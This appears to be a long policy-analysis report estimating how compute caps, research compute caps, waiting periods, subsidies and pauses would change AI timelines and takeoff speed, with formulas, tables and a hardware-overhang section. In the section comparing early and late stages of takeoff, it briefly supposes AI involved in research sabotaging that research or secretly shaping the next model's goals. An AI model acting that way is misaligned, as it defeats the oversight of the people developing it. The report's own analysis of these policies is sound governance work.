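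Some innovations are worth far more than others, so losing half of them could mean losing more or less than half of the progress. For example, if nine innovations each improve efficiency 1.2-fold and a tenth improves it 50-fold, a cap that rules out only the tenth leaves 90% of the innovations but reduces the total gain from 258-fold to about 5-fold. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so the relevant scale for delays is logarithmic, and on that scale only 30% of the progress is left.

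*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) weighs innovations by the size of their gains instead of counting them, using a literature review and tests on a scaled-down GPT-2. Three innovations that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. The paper roughly estimates that innovations that help only at large scale account for about 99% of the cumulative gain.

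However, an innovation that benefits only large models may still take little compute to discover. According to Barnett's data, the original transformer experiments used a machine with about 1% of the capacity of eight H100s. Barnett's hardware cap would therefore have allowed researchers to invent the transformer, but a tight limit on training runs would have removed most of its benefit.

The transformer may not be typical. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory that looked unimpressive on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew. Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher on the opposite problem, ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. In both cases, researchers need large experiments to tell which ideas are worth keeping.

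### How far algorithmic progress depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer to see how much each contributed, and compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one, and they extrapolate it to several hundredfold at 2023 computing budgets.

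Together, these changes account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more at larger scales. If much of the progress came from a few old ideas becoming more useful as companies bought more chips, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas, then a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress even if it left researchers free to experiment.

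Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates this effect from an earlier version of the same figures. It estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every seven, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. In the example with a milestone two years away, a cap might freeze training runs at their current size but leave experiments alone. The milestone would then be about four years away if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, and almost eight if the freeze slowed them in the proportion that Forethought estimates. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, freezing experimental compute as well would eventually nearly stop growth.

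These figures are extrapolated from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that their conclusions extend about 100,000 times beyond their experiments. The experiments also did not test better training data, which could be a large part of the explanation.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with every pairing of one year's published methods and one year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better methods improved it 3.7-fold. These gains appeared in models small enough to train under a fairly tight cap on training compute, so progress on data might continue under such a cap. But Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, and their small experiments could have missed methods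 that help mainly at scale.

Evidence from released models suggests that compute matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Its regression assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, so it may credit compute with some gains from algorithms that work better in large models. This makes little difference when estimating the effect of a limit on training runs, because the limit would remove both kinds of gain.

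For models below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, low benchmark score fell 50-fold. A compute limit would therefore probably delay the first model with a dangerous capability more than it would delay later models that can match it with less compute. A planner has to decide whether the timelines axis measures the arrival of the first model or of the later ones.

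None of this evidence comes from inside the leading companies, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that it is not publicly known how far compute limits their research. The paper also gives a speculative estimate that an international ban on frontier research, backed by criminal penalties, could cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level. If algorithms matter more when companies have more compute, such a ban would be harder to maintain while training runs kept growing. Forethought argues that larger runs would make the best algorithms easier to notice, even for researchers who implemented them badly.

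### Lead times and policies that speed AI up

Growth in compute may slow without any policy. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argues that investors will expand in steps and check the returns before paying for the next one. Each step takes longer than the last, because companies that once rented chips now have to build data centres and will eventually need new chip factories:

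| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

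Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, although its article also mentions eight months. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay the cluster to about 2035.

A natural slowdown in compute growth weakens some policies and strengthens others, depending on their design. A rule that limits compute growth to twofold a year halves the exponential growth rate if companies would otherwise have managed fourfold, but reduces it by only 12% if they would have managed 2.2-fold. A rule that takes away half of companies' compute causes a longer delay when growth is slow, because they take longer to double what they have left. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, this delay is six months at fourfold growth and more than ten months at 2.2-fold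 growth.

The same arithmetic works for policies that shorten timelines, such as chip subsidies, quicker permits for data centres and power plants, or a large government AI project. If a subsidy gave companies 25% more compute than they would otherwise have had, and compute was growing fourfold a year, a milestone would arrive about two months earlier.

Lead times determine which milestones a subsidy can affect. A new chip factory that a government starts funding in December 2026 would probably produce nothing before 2031, so its chips could not bring forward an Automated Coder that arrives in 2028. Faster permits could have an effect sooner, especially for data centres that already have money and chips. Subsidies for buying chips could take effect within months, but if factories are already at full capacity, they would mostly change who gets the chips.

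### Forecasts that already include policy

A planner who adds a policy's delay to a published forecast may count part of the delay twice. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects AI to match the best engineers at AI companies in 2031. It cites government intervention as one reason its date is later than the AI Futures Project's. The 2031 date therefore already includes some of the effect of future regulation.

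Suppose a forecast has a mean arrival date of January 2031 and assumes a 40% chance of a policy that would delay arrival by 18 months. That mean already includes 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 months of expected delay. The mean date is therefore around late May 2030 without the policy and around late November 2031 with it. A planner who added the full 18 months to January 2031 would get July 2032, more than seven months too late.

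Forecasters do not always make clear which kind of date they are giving. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier forecasts had been unclear. Their supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none.

Scenario sets can have the same problem. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any intervention by that government so that officials can use the scenarios to test policies. Officials can therefore add the effect of a British policy without counting it twice, but they would still need to check what the scenarios assume about the United States and China.

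### A procedure for estimating the delay

A planner can make the estimate in four steps. The example is a hypothetical tax that leaves AI companies with 30% less compute than they would otherwise have.

1. **State the baseline.** Give the expected date without the policy and the growth in compute behind it, including any slowdown from lead times. Here the milestone is two years away and compute grows fourfold a year.
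2. **State which input the policy restricts, by how much and when.** The tax reduces compute for both training and experiments. It takes effect in one year and is still in force when the milestone arrives.
3. **Choose several responses of progress to that input.** At one extreme, algorithmic progress does not slow at all. At the other, it slows in proportion to compute, to 70% of its usual speed. For a middle case, the planner can borrow an assumption from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of the period after the Automated Coder, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Applied to algorithms, this means that a 30% cut slows them to about 84% of their usual speed.
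4. **Report a range.** Calculate the delay for each response and for more than one estimate of how fast algorithms improve.

| Speed of algorithmic progress under the tax | Delay if algorithms normally improve 3.5-fold a year | Delay if they normally improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 84% | 2.8 months | 2.7 months |
| 70% | 3.9 months | 4.2 months |

The tax therefore delays the milestone by about one to four months. If the chance of arrival is 10% a year, as in the waiting-period example, this delay moves about one to three percentage points of probability into the later column. The delay also depends on the baseline date. The tax causes no delay if the milestone arrives within a year, before the tax takes effect, and a longer delay if the milestone is further away, because algorithms have more time to fall behind. A planner with a full forecast can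 repeat the calculation for each possible date and weight each result by that date's probability.

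## Estimating how far a policy changes takeoff speed

When AI does much of AI research, a rule that slows the research also slows the improvement of the AI doing it. A policy that stays in force through takeoff can therefore change how long takeoff lasts as well as when it starts. Of such policies, forecasters have mostly studied waiting periods and research compute caps, which limit the share of a company's compute that may go to capability research.

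### The feedback loop

Suppose a company needs eight months of research, at today's speed, to produce a new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The first generation takes eight months, the next four, then two, then one. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the one before, because the company has already used the easy ideas, every generation takes eight months and progress doesn't accelerate. Takeoff speed depends on how much each generation speeds up research compared with how much more research the next one needs.

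AI already speeds up research. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derived their 1.7-fold figure from METR's report.

### The AI Futures Model

Most published estimates of how policies affect takeoff come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which simulates the feedback loop between AI progress and AI research inside a leading company. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced it to predict milestones from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, AI speeds up research through faster coding and better research taste. Extra coding labour helps less when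 chips are scarce, because the company needs chips to run experiments.

The model has 33 parameters, and a few matter most for takeoff. One is the effective compute needed for the Automated Coder, which determines when takeoff starts. The forecasters originally set it from METR's time horizons. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said they preferred to use coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

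Another is how quickly research taste improves. The model measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post that presents a variant of the model, AI gains three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The value of taste rises exponentially, so three standard deviations make research ideas about 3.7 times as good, and nine about 50 times as good. Nobody has observed a researcher nine standard deviations above the median, so the estimates at the top of this scale are largely guesses.

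The response of research to experiment compute matters most for a cap. The AI Futures Project estimated it by polling AI researchers.

### Research compute caps

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for a cap. Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, then shift some of it from capability research to serving customers and safety work. In an illustrative example, a company reduces capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and increases the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI-driven research sharply accelerates progress) by a year.

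The estimate depends on what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, so experiments, data generation, training and the internal use of AI for these tasks all fall under the cap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the proposal's website, argues that extra auditing could limit the error in measuring this compute to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company capped at 15% could really be using 21% for capability research, 40% more than the rule allows.

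A rule that only requires more safety research might not slow takeoff at all. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving compute from capability research to safety delays the end of takeoff, but moving it from customers to safety leaves every capability date unchanged. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids this problem by setting minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety. For example, minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety leave at most 5% for capability research.

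### Why a tenfold cut slows takeoff about sixfold

Suppose a company loses nine-tenths of its research compute, with the same proportional cut to experiments, AI researchers and training runs. The formula that multiplies training compute by software efficiency estimates the effect poorly. Dividing training compute by ten implies that the company's best model becomes much less capable overnight, although the company still has that model. Leaving past training compute unchanged understates the effect of the cut, because each new algorithm then raises the value of compute the company used years ago.

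A modified version of the AI Futures Model treats training as one continuous run, in which a better algorithm improves only the compute spent after its discovery. Let K be the effective compute that has gone into the best model, T the training compute spent per year, and A software efficiency. Then:

growth rate of K = T × A / K

Software efficiency follows the same kind of law as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, with λ for the response to compute and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find:

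growth rate of A ∝ (research compute)^λ / A^β

The cut immediately makes K grow ten times more slowly. Growth in software efficiency slows by less, so A rises relative to K and K's growth partly recovers. If the chip supply then stays fixed, K and A eventually grow at the same rate.

To find the lasting slowdown, compare this company with one that kept its compute, at the point where each reaches the same K. Call the slowdown N. With a tenth of the training compute, the first company can progress only N times more slowly if its software is 10/N times as efficient. But it has then used up more of the easy ideas, which slows its research by a factor of (10/N)^β. Having less compute for research slows it by another 10^λ. Therefore:

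N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β

which gives N = 10^((λ+β)/(1+β)).

If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, λ is 0.5. With β = 1, a tenfold cut in compute then slows takeoff by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6. The slowdown would be 3.2-fold if ideas did not get harder to find, and would approach tenfold if they got harder very quickly.

In simulations across the AI Futures Project's parameter ranges, cutting a company's chip supply to a tenth slows takeoff by a median factor of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. A stretch of takeoff that would last a year with a fixed chip supply would last about six years after the cut. The result depends little on when during takeoff the cut happens. The slowdown could be larger if the company had to train new models from scratch, because the simulations assume it can keep building on its existing ones.

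The same formula works for smaller cuts. A cut from 64% to 15% of compute is 4.3-fold, and slows takeoff about threefold if λ is 0.5 and β is 1. ronbodkin gives July 2027 as the AI Futures Project's median date for top-expert-dominating AI, six months after Larsen and Dean's cap would start. With a threefold slowdown, those six months would become about 18, a delay of about one year. This matches Larsen and Dean's estimate but doesn't independently support it, because the formula and the forecast both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

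### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but calls for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He is concerned about what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. His proposal includes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

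Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment for each new model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, gives the new date as January instead of November.

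Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effects of both the waits and the pretraining delay. Gould and Bostock used the same model for the waits but measured the delay to superintelligence. The table puts their results next to the estimate for the compute cap:

| Policy | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
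| 15% research compute cap | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60–90 day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
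| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

Lifland's figures for the 60–90 day wait assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might be able to avoid the wait by using many small updates.

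annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a rule that would make this harder. A company would register each saved version of a model with an auditor and could use it only for safety testing until the wait ended. The rule would apply to a whole family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait, so small steps would eventually add up to a new wait.

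### Why the delays differ so much from the waits

The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait because the losses compound. Researchers using an older model make less progress, so the next model arrives later, and the one after that later still. However, they do not lose the full wait with every generation because, as Gould and Bostock explain, they continue their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

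This is why multiplying the wait by the number of generations overestimates the delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day wait as far too short, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, or 12 weeks, but the delay would be that long only if all research stopped during each wait. The modelled delays are about four to five weeks.

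A simple approximation gives similar results. If the speed of research depends only on how good the available AI is, and the wait is short compared with the time that speed takes to double, then:

extra time ≈ length of wait × ln(final research speed / starting research speed)

If AI makes research eight times faster over the course of takeoff, the logarithm is about 2.1, so a 60-day wait adds about 125 days and a 14-day wait about 29 days. If AI only doubles the speed of research, the 60-day wait adds about 42 days, and if AI does not speed up research at all, it adds nothing. A waiting period therefore adds the most time when AI accelerates research the most, which is also when takeoff is fast. The AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt that takeoff will be fast may accept such a rule, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

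Anthropic's pretraining delay has a much smaller effect because it takes away very little that the company needs for research. Its researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and improving existing models, and the training run can use whatever they discover before it starts. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to each new model. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

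### Early and late stages of takeoff

A cap slows every stage of takeoff by roughly the same factor, so it adds the most time to the stages that would have been longest. If takeoff accelerates, those are the early stages. A waiting period has little effect early on, when a two-month-old model is almost as good as the newest one, but it slows progress more in the late stages, when a model that old may be far behind.

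The table below compares the two using a simple calculation in which research speed is proportional to the capability of the AI that researchers can use. The cap slows progress threefold. Each figure is the number of months that research speed takes to double:

| No rule | Threefold slowdown from a cap | 60-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| 6 | 18 | 7.3 | 10.7 |
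| 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

The bottom row is the easiest to check. If research speed doubles every two months under a 60-day wait, researchers are always using AI that is half as good as the newest model, so they work at half the speed they otherwise could. Without the wait, speed would double every month.

The cap adds 44 months over these four doublings, more than half of them in the first. The 60-day wait adds about one month to each doubling. The nine-month wait, the AI Futures Project's best guess at a good length, allows faster progress than the cap at first but slower by the end.

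The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late in takeoff, when moving too quickly is more dangerous and researchers would have more capable AI to help with safety work and governance. A long wait also delays the point at which AI involved in research could sabotage it or secretly shape the next model's goals. But extra time at lower capability levels may be useful if a company cannot protect its models, because rivals would find less worth stealing or copying.

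In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long term.

### Acting before takeoff

A cap's starting date affects whether it mainly lengthens timelines or slows takeoff. If it starts well before the Automated Coder is developed, much of the delay comes before takeoff and lengthens timelines. Companies also keep buying chips during the delay, so they enter takeoff with more compute than they would have had on the original date. ronbodkin's model assumes that compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. If a cap delays the Automated Coder by a year, 15% of a company's compute at that point equals 42% of what it would have had on the original date.

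Suppose the Automated Coder is one year away, takeoff would then last another year, and a cap halves the pace of takeoff for a given stock of chips. For simplicity, assume the stock of chips doesn't grow during takeoff.

- A cap that starts at the Automated Coder leaves timelines unchanged and lengthens takeoff from 12 months to 24.
- A cap that starts today and delays the Automated Coder by a year leaves takeoff at about 11 months, because the extra chips slightly more than cancel the slowdown.

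Top-expert-dominating AI arrives about three years from now in both cases, but the early cap changes timelines while the late cap changes takeoff speed. A planner who assigns the whole delay to the same axis for both policies would therefore put at least one of them in the wrong cell.

A planner who wants more time in a particular part of takeoff also has to guess when that part will come. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that begins and ends too early may add no time to the critical period, or even shorten it. It argues instead for rules that governments can adjust as they learn more, such as a tax with a variable rate or a cap that rises over time. The effect of ending a rule depends partly on the chips companies have built up, which is the subject of the hardware-overhang debate.

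### Estimates from other models

Nearly all of these delay estimates come from the AI Futures Model, so Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock shows only that they got similar results from the same model. Lifland describes his figures for the 60–90 day wait as medians of wide distributions. His range of 3.5 to 5 months covers only the difference between waiting 60 and 90 days, and the uncertainty about the delay from either wait is much larger.

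The model also failed to predict the recent acceleration. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Half of those reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. This median date moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May 2026, because that implied slower growth. They consider their explanations for the model's error highly preliminary.

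Other models offer a rough check on the cap's estimated effect. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a cut in compute eventually causes a delay equal to the time compute takes to grow back. A 4.3-fold cut causes a delay of about 13 months if compute grows fourfold a year, or 17 months if it grows 2.8-fold. These delays are close to Larsen and Dean's estimate, although the model leaves out the feedback loop. But a permanent cut in this model eventually delays every milestone by the same amount, so the cap would lengthen timelines without changing takeoff speed. A waiting period would change neither timelines nor takeoff speed.

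In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same researchers, a 4.3-fold cut in compute would slow software progress about 1.9-fold. Once AI does the research, the cut would also reduce labour, because the AI researchers run on the same chips. The slowdown could then be as large as 4.3-fold. The threefold slowdown calculated earlier is between these two estimates.

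Tadepalli also disputes METR's estimate that 80% of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive, and allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. If that is right, compute caps would have more effect than METR's figure suggests, and waiting periods would have less.

ronbodkin's variant tests the assumption about research taste. It splits taste into two skills: making small-scale results work at large scale, and judging whether a measured improvement has any real value. AI can practise the first against quick feedback, but the second is hard to measure, so the baseline version has it improve six times more slowly. Top-expert-dominating AI then arrives in February 2029. If both skills improve at the rate in the AI Futures Model, it arrives in June 2027. This one assumption moves the date by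 20 months, which is more than any delay in the table of policies.

METR's simpler, eight-parameter model also gave a slower forecast in February 2026, with AI doing more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. METR still expected research output to grow 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste.

Uncertainty about the baseline also affects how much probability a policy moves between cells. Suppose a grid counts takeoff as fast if it lasts less than a year. Under a cap that triples its length, takeoff is fast only if it would otherwise have lasted less than four months. Under a waiting period that adds three months, it is fast if it would otherwise have lasted less than nine. A planner who thinks takeoff would probably last six months without either policy should therefore expect the cap, but not the waiting period, to move it out of the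 fast column. A takeoff that would otherwise last three months would stay in the fast column under either policy.

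## Hardware overhang: whether a pause leads to a faster takeoff

A pause stops companies from developing more capable models, but it need not stop them from buying chips. When it ends, they may be able to do research much faster than when it began. This is the hardware-overhang argument, and it has four steps:

1. A government, or a group of companies, halts the development of more capable models.
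2. Chip factories keep running, so the stock of chips keeps growing.
3. The pause ends, and companies can use the larger stock for AI research.
4. Research goes faster than it would have without the pause, so takeoff takes less time.

Even if all four steps are right, a pause might not leave the world worse off. Opponents of a pause usually argue that it would, because people would have less time to work on safety and adapt while AI was at its most dangerous. But a pause can shorten takeoff and still delay its end, and the extra time before takeoff may be more valuable than the time lost during it.

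### Where the argument came from

The idea is older than the proposals for a pause. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined that chips kept getting cheaper while researchers failed to work out the software for general intelligence. Whoever found the software would then have enough computing power to run many copies of it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave this possibility as one reason takeoff might be fast. In both cases, unused computing power built up because researchers lacked a key idea, not because a rule held them back.

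Some people concluded that developers should move quickly, according to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reasoned that if the smartest AI always needed most of the world's chips to run, no single discovery could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of copies, and people would have time to adapt.

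Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used this argument in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He considered four scenarios, combining short or long timelines with a slow or fast takeoff. He preferred short timelines and a slow takeoff, partly because he thought shorter timelines would leave less of an overhang and so make a slow takeoff more likely.

The argument became a common objection to pausing after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, described it as a consideration against the restrictions he supported. In what he calls the ramp-up phase, the largest training runs grow because developers spend more and chips become more efficient. If developers are already spending as much as they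 are willing to before takeoff, they cannot suddenly increase their spending during it. A cap on training runs could postpone the ramp-up to a more dangerous time.

### Chips, methods and copies

People use "overhang" for several things that a pause can build up:

- A hardware overhang is a stock of chips larger than current AI development uses.
- An algorithmic overhang is a set of better methods that researchers have found but that companies have not yet used in their largest models.
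- A deployment overhang is the capacity to run many more copies of the best model than anyone is running.

A deployment overhang can arise without a pause, because training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it. When a company finishes training, it can use the same chips to run many copies. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, from the 2023 debate, estimates that a company that spends 100 times as much on training can run ten times as many copies. It has 100 times as much computing power and can train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, but each copy then takes ten times as much computing power to run.

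The type of overhang depends on what the policy stops. A cap on the largest training runs lets both chips and methods improve, so it can create all three types. A halt to all capability research lets the stock of chips keep growing but prevents most new methods. A halt to chip production creates no hardware overhang, and no algorithmic overhang either if companies can use new methods as they find them.

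### A worked example

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives equations that show how much a hardware overhang could shorten takeoff. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI:

speed of AI progress = φ × √(compute used for capability research)

Here φ measures how productive research is with the best AI available, so it rises as AI improves. In Gan's main scenario, a company uses half its compute for capability research, its total compute quadruples every year, and takeoff normally takes 18 months.

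Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so fourfold growth in compute each year doubles research speed, even before counting the help from better AI. One unit of research is the amount that the first year's compute makes possible, not counting that help. After t years, the company has done 2^t − 1 units, so an 18-month takeoff requires 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units. A pause does not change this requirement, because φ depends only on how capable AI is.

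Now suppose the company pauses for a year at the start of takeoff, makes no software progress, and keeps buying chips. It misses the first unit of research, so it finishes at the time T when:

2^T − 2 = 1.83

This gives T = 1.94 years, or 23.2 months. Once the pause ends, takeoff lasts about 11.2 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays top-expert-dominating AI by only 5.2 months.

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and takeoff would still normally take 18 months, it lasts 12.7 months after the pause and ends 6.7 months late. If the chip supply is also frozen during the pause, takeoff lasts the full 18 months and ends 12 months late. The table applies the same calculation to other pauses, with all times in months:

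| Length of pause | Takeoff if compute grows fourfold a year | Delay to its end | Takeoff if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Delay to its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 | 5.8 | 23.8 |

In this model, a longer pause always makes takeoff shorter, but it also always makes it end later.

The extra chips matter most at the beginning of takeoff. Just after a one-year pause, research goes twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without the pause. By the end of takeoff it goes only about 1.35 times as fast, because without the pause the company would have spent longer in takeoff and bought more chips during it. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 2.9 months to cover the second half of the capability range without a pause and 2.1 months after one, so nearly all the reduction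 in takeoff time comes from the earlier, less dangerous half.

These results depend on how much extra compute speeds up research. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If speed instead grew with the square root of compute, the same increase would make it only 3.2 times as fast. Under the fivefold estimate, takeoff after a one-year pause lasts about ten months and ends four months later than it would have without the pause.

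An algorithmic overhang could matter even more. Suppose researchers spend the year finding methods that double the speed of research at every stage, but can use them only when the pause ends. Takeoff then lasts 6.5 months and ends two weeks late. A pause that stops large training runs but allows other research might therefore gain little time overall.

A planner also has to choose a growth rate for compute. OpenAI's total stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI notes that companies may still be able to increase the compute in their training runs fivefold a year. The growth rate of the total stock is the better one for estimating an overhang, because the stock limits how much compute a company can move into research when a pause ends.

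### How the pause ends

A larger stock of chips speeds up takeoff only if companies can use it for research. After a one-year pause with fourfold growth, one eighth of a company's compute is as much as half of it was before. A company that restarts with one eighth of its compute on capability research therefore repeats the original 18-month takeoff, exactly a year late. Gan calls the equation behind this result the replay identity:

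x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

K(u) is the company's compute u months into the original path, G is its growth rate, x₀ is the original research share, and τ is the length of the pause. The left side is research compute after the pause, and the right side is research compute at the same stage without one. A longer pause requires a smaller research share. The share is 1/32 after a two-year pause with fourfold annual growth, and 1/5 after a one-year pause with 2.5-fold annual growth.

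The company can use the remaining chips for customers or safety research. Gan illustrates the benefit with a scenario in which takeoff at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the company pauses for a year at the start, moves its research compute to safety and then follows the original path, the chance falls to 15%. If the pause starts six weeks later and capability research then goes back to using half of compute, the chance falls only to 20%. Both figures depend on an assumed rate of progress in safety research, which nobody has measured.

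A replay requires a research compute cap that stays in force throughout takeoff. A company that broke the cap and went back to using half its compute for research would double its research speed after a one-year pause and quadruple it after a two-year pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that enforcement gets harder as an overhang grows, because cheating brings a larger gain and more companies and countries can afford to reach the forbidden level.

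A pause might also end without any such cap. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways in which a limit on training compute could disappear suddenly:

- The limit expires and the government does not renew it.
- The limit was due to end when some condition was met, and this happens.
- The government repeals it, perhaps because a rival's progress has alarmed the public.
- A court finds it illegal.

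AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what will follow a cap on training compute. It prefers a cap that rises gradually, or safety audits of large training runs, to a cap that simply ends. A tax on research compute would also let companies use more chips over time, since they would pay more as AI became more valuable. This would reduce the overhang somewhat, but the tax would also do less to slow AI development. Another option is to keep a slowly rising cap until AI progress has slowed for technical reasons, so that lifting the cap no longer causes a jump.

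How a pause ends can determine whether a scenario grid classes the takeoff as fast or slow. Suppose a grid counts takeoff as fast if it lasts less than a year. With compute growing fourfold a year, takeoff after the one-year pause lasts 11.2 months if the pause ends abruptly and 18 months if it ends with a replay, so only the abrupt end leads to a fast takeoff. A planner who saw a 30% chance of an abrupt end and was sure of everything else in the example would put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, takeoff would be slow however the pause ended.

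### Whether companies would catch up

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress depends on the passage of time, so companies jump to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so the whole delay remains. AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between the two. In the worked example, the company makes up 6.8 of the 12 months.

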